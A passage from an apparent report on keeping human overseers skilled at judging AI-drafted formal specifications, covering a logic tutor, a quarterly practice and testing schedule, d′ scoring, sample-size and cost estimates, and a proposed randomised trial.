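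The tutor adapts by keeping a score for each misconception, treating them all as equally likely at first. Each mistake raises the score of the misconception behind it, and recent mistakes count more than old ones. The tutor then generates more formulas containing the relevant operators, so a learner who keeps leaving out "always" sees more formulas that need it. After at least five wrong answers, the learner also gets a short text that describes the most likely misconception and explains why it is wrong.

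By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 530 of them (23.44%) wrong. Leaving out "always" accounted for 29% of the mistakes. The average user answered about nine questions and made two mistakes, so many probably never made the five mistakes that trigger the longer explanation.

The 2025 paper reports neither learning gains nor retention. The 2026 talk models how people's chance of a correct answer changes with the number of questions they have answered, allowing for the person and the difficulty of the formula. This can show progress during use, but the talk includes no comparison group or later test. A similar tutor for misconceptions about programming languages "appears to improve understanding", according to a 2024 abstract from the SPLASH conference.

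The tutor is free and open source, and its code repository, brownplt's *LTL Tutor*, offers it for self-study as well as classes. It would suit overseers who need to read temporal logic. But its questions give the whole requirement in one sentence, so people don't get practice at noticing unstated requirements.

### A quarterly schedule

Here is one way to fit the activities into 13 weeks:

| Activity | Weeks | Amount | Hours |
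|---|---|---|---|
| Judge specifications, some with seeded faults | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 60 specifications, 10 per session | 6 |
| Write a specification before opening the AI's draft | 2, 6, 10 | 3 specifications | 3 |
| Write and debug a small program without AI | 8 | 1 program | 3 |
| Take an unaided test | 13 | 20 specifications to judge and 1 to write | 2 |
| Total | | 80 to judge, 4 to write, 1 program | 14 |

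This takes about 3% of a full-time job. The estimate of judging time is based on the capture-the-flag experiment, in which people who drew routes needed about four minutes per specification. At that rate, ten specifications take 40 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes of each session for feedback.

The intervals are a guess. Monthly practice worked better than quarterly for resuscitation skills, and spacing helps people remember facts, but nobody has compared intervals for judging specifications. Beginners should probably start with sessions a few days apart.

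The three hours of programming are the least certain part of the schedule. They are there for practice at debugging, and there are only three because Heid's calculus students needed little practice working by hand. If a trial showed that programming made no difference to how well people judge specifications, an organisation could use the time for practice on additional faulty specifications.

### Why sound specifications belong in the test

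If every specification in the test were faulty, a person could get full marks by rejecting everything. If half are sound, rejecting or accepting everything scores 50%. This matters because Siu and colleagues found that people tend to approve specifications whether or not they are valid.

The percentage of correct answers still hides the kind of mistake a person makes. An examiner needs two separate rates. A hit is a faulty specification that the person rejects, and a false alarm is a sound one that the person rejects. Sensitivity, written *d′*, combines them:

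*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. Someone who finds 80% of the faults and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound specifications has a *d′* of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Someone who can't tell faulty specifications from sound ones has a *d′* of 0.

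These are possible results for a test with ten faulty and ten sound specifications:

| Overseer | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Balanced | 8 | 2 | 80% | 1.68 |
| Lenient | 6 | 1 | 75% | 1.53 |
| Strict | 9 | 4 | 75% | 1.53 |

The formula is undefined for rates of exactly 0% or 100%. A common solution is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total, which gives the first two overseers a *d′* of 0.

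The lenient and strict overseers are equally good at telling sound specifications from faulty ones, but the lenient one misses four faults and the strict one misses one. The lenient overseer may just need to be more suspicious, and leniency is easier to correct than a lack of skill. If someone's hit rate falls while *d′* stays the same, they have probably become more lenient rather than less skilled.

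The same calculation gives a slightly better result for the Python programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. They rejected 49% of the incorrect postconditions and 26% of the correct ones, so their *d′* was about 0.6, which is low but better than guessing.

People may be less alert in real work, where most specifications may be sound, than in a test where half are faulty. An organisation could measure this by occasionally planting a fault in ordinary work, provided someone reliably removes it before the specification goes into use.

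### How many faults it takes to notice a decline

Suppose an overseer finds 80% of faults at first and 65% later. They now miss 35% of faults instead of 20%, so an organisation would want to know. A standard test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. The number of faulty specifications needed in each period is

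*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall half as large, from 80% to 72.5%, would take about 500 faulty specifications per period.

The quarterly test contains only ten faulty items, so one person would need more than three years to complete 135, and nearly seven to complete both periods. Counting the faulty practice items as well would shorten each period to about ten months, but people may take practice less seriously, and they improve as they go.

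Individual results also matter if the test has consequences. Suppose the pass mark is seven of the ten faults. An overseer who finds 80% of faults in the long run would fail about 12% of the time, and one who finds 65% would pass about 51% of the time. Combining four quarterly tests and requiring 29 of the 40 faults would reduce these errors to about 9% and 21%.

The consequences should therefore be based on a year's results and be easy to reverse. An overseer who falls short could get extra practice and a second reviewer until the results improve. There should also be a limit on false alarms, such as ten in 40 sound specifications, so that an overseer can't pass by rejecting everything.

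### Pooling results across a team

A team of 14 would judge 140 faulty specifications each quarter. That is enough to detect a fall in the team's average from 80% to 65%, assuming that the answers are independent and the tests are equally hard.

If everyone gets the same ten faults, one unlucky choice affects the whole team's score. Suppose two of the ten are so obscure that nobody finds them. A team that still finds 80% of the others would score 64%, which looks almost exactly like the decline the test is meant to detect. To avoid this, the examiner could write a large set of faults in advance and randomly assign them to people and quarters.

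Pooling can also hide a serious problem with one person. If 13 people stay at 80% and one drops to 20%, the average falls only to about 76%. If beginners replace experienced people, the average falls even though nobody has lost skill. The organisation should compare the same people over time and report newcomers separately.

### Cost, cheating and stale items

The 14 overseers would spend 196 hours a quarter on the regime. They would also need new material, perhaps 60 specifications for practice and 60 for the test, so that only four or five people get each test specification.

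Writing good items takes time. In a study by Prasad and colleagues, two experts took a month to analyse 277 incorrect examples written by students, or roughly an hour per example if they worked full time. At that rate, 120 items would bring the whole team's total to 316 hours a quarter, about two-thirds of one full-time job. That may be reasonable for medical devices, but not for a company's holiday calendar.

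Experts can't reliably guess which faults people will miss. Course staff refined the faulty programs in Examplar over several years, but the programs still didn't cover most of the students' misunderstandings. An organisation's own near misses are probably a better source of faults to practise on, since they include some that fooled its staff.

Automatic tools can produce faults with little effort, but some will not be real faults. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that makes small changes to Dafny programs to see whether their specifications reject the changed versions. Of the 284 accepted changes that the researchers examined, 157 did not alter what the program did. Deleting a clause from a specification may also leave its meaning unchanged, because another clause may already imply the deleted one. Software can detect such redundant clauses in linear temporal logic, but no method works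 for every Dafny or Lean specification.

People may also learn to pass the test without getting better at the job. If the missing clause always concerns repeated items, they will look for repeated items. If they know that exactly ten of the 20 specifications are faulty, they can work out some answers by counting, so the number should vary. Colleagues may share answers, which is a good reason to retire each test item after the quarter it appears in. Some may use AI in secret, as many participants did in Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, so somebody should supervise the test.

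Requiring a concrete case for every rejection would prevent lucky guesses and make marking easier, since software can often check the case.

### Exercises that share the AI's blind spots

An AI could write hundreds of faulty specifications for practice in minutes, but they may not include the kinds of fault it tends to overlook. Overseers would then practise mostly on faults an AI reviewer could catch.

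The answers may be wrong too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.5 have difficulty telling a specification that fits the requirement from one that only fits a faulty program. If an AI labels the second kind as sound, an overseer who finds the fault loses a mark and may learn to ignore such faults. Anyone who can supply a counterexample should be able to get the answer corrected.

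A score also depends heavily on which faults the test contains. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) examines an automatic check for programs that run on graphics chips. The check caught 91% of simple planted faults, such as a swapped arithmetic operator, but only 21% of faults in numerical precision. It would score 84% on a test with nine simple faults for every precision fault, and 56% on a test with equal numbers of each. A person's score could vary in the same way, so the examiner should keep the mix of faults constant and report a separate score for each kind.

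Some items should come from faults that AI is known to miss. The nine specification errors that only the human reviewer caught in the study by Wang and colleagues are good candidates, because each came with everything an exercise needs, including a corrected version. They are better for practice than for a test, because people can look them up once they are public.

AI can still do much of the routine work, such as varying the setting of a fault that a person has chosen or drafting the plain description of the goal. A logic program can calculate the answers to questions about what a formula permits. The LTL Tutor avoided using language models to translate formulas into English because its developers feared incorrect translations.

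### A trial of the regime

A trial could recruit engineers who approve specifications at work and randomly assign them to three groups for a year:

| Group | Activity |
|---|---|
| Full regime | All 14 hours each quarter |
| Test only | The two-hour unaided test each quarter, with feedback and the same consequences |
| Reading | 14 hours each quarter reading guides and examples about specification errors |

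All three groups would keep using AI at work. Comparing the full-regime group with the reading group would show whether active practice achieves more than spending the same time reading about the subject. The test-only group would show how much of any benefit comes from the test alone, which the examples from mathematics teaching and aviation can't.

Everyone would take an unaided test at the start and another after a year. The final test would contain 20 faulty and 20 sound specifications that no participant had seen, including kinds of fault that the practice sessions had not covered. Markers should not know which group each participant was in. The main result would be *d′*, with hits and false alarms reported separately.

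Participants would also judge some specifications that come with an AI's favourable summary, because better unaided skill may not protect them from automation bias. If the participants' employers agree, the researchers could plant a few faults in their ordinary work to see whether they use the skill there. Another test three months after the practice stops would show whether any benefit has lasted.

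The trial should be large enough to detect a modest benefit, such as finding 80% of faults instead of 72.5%. That takes about 500 judgements of faulty specifications per group if the answers are independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 between them and 20 faulty specifications per person, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many judgements, or about 73 people per group. More than half of the nursing students dropped out of the year-long resuscitation study, so it would be safer to recruit about 150 per group, or 450 in total.

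That many overseers would be hard to find, so a smaller trial with students could come first. It could build on Cunha and colleagues' experiment, because the research artifact for *Assessing the impact of hints in learning formal specification* contains almost everything needed to repeat it, along with the data and analysis scripts. Researchers could add a group that only reads about errors, extend the gap before the final test from a week to several months, and have participants judge specifications as well as write them.

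If the test-only group did about as well as the full-regime group, organisations could save 12 of the 14 hours. If neither did better than the reading group, organisations would have little reason to adopt the regime, and more reason to rely on tools like PICK that help people judge specifications while they work.
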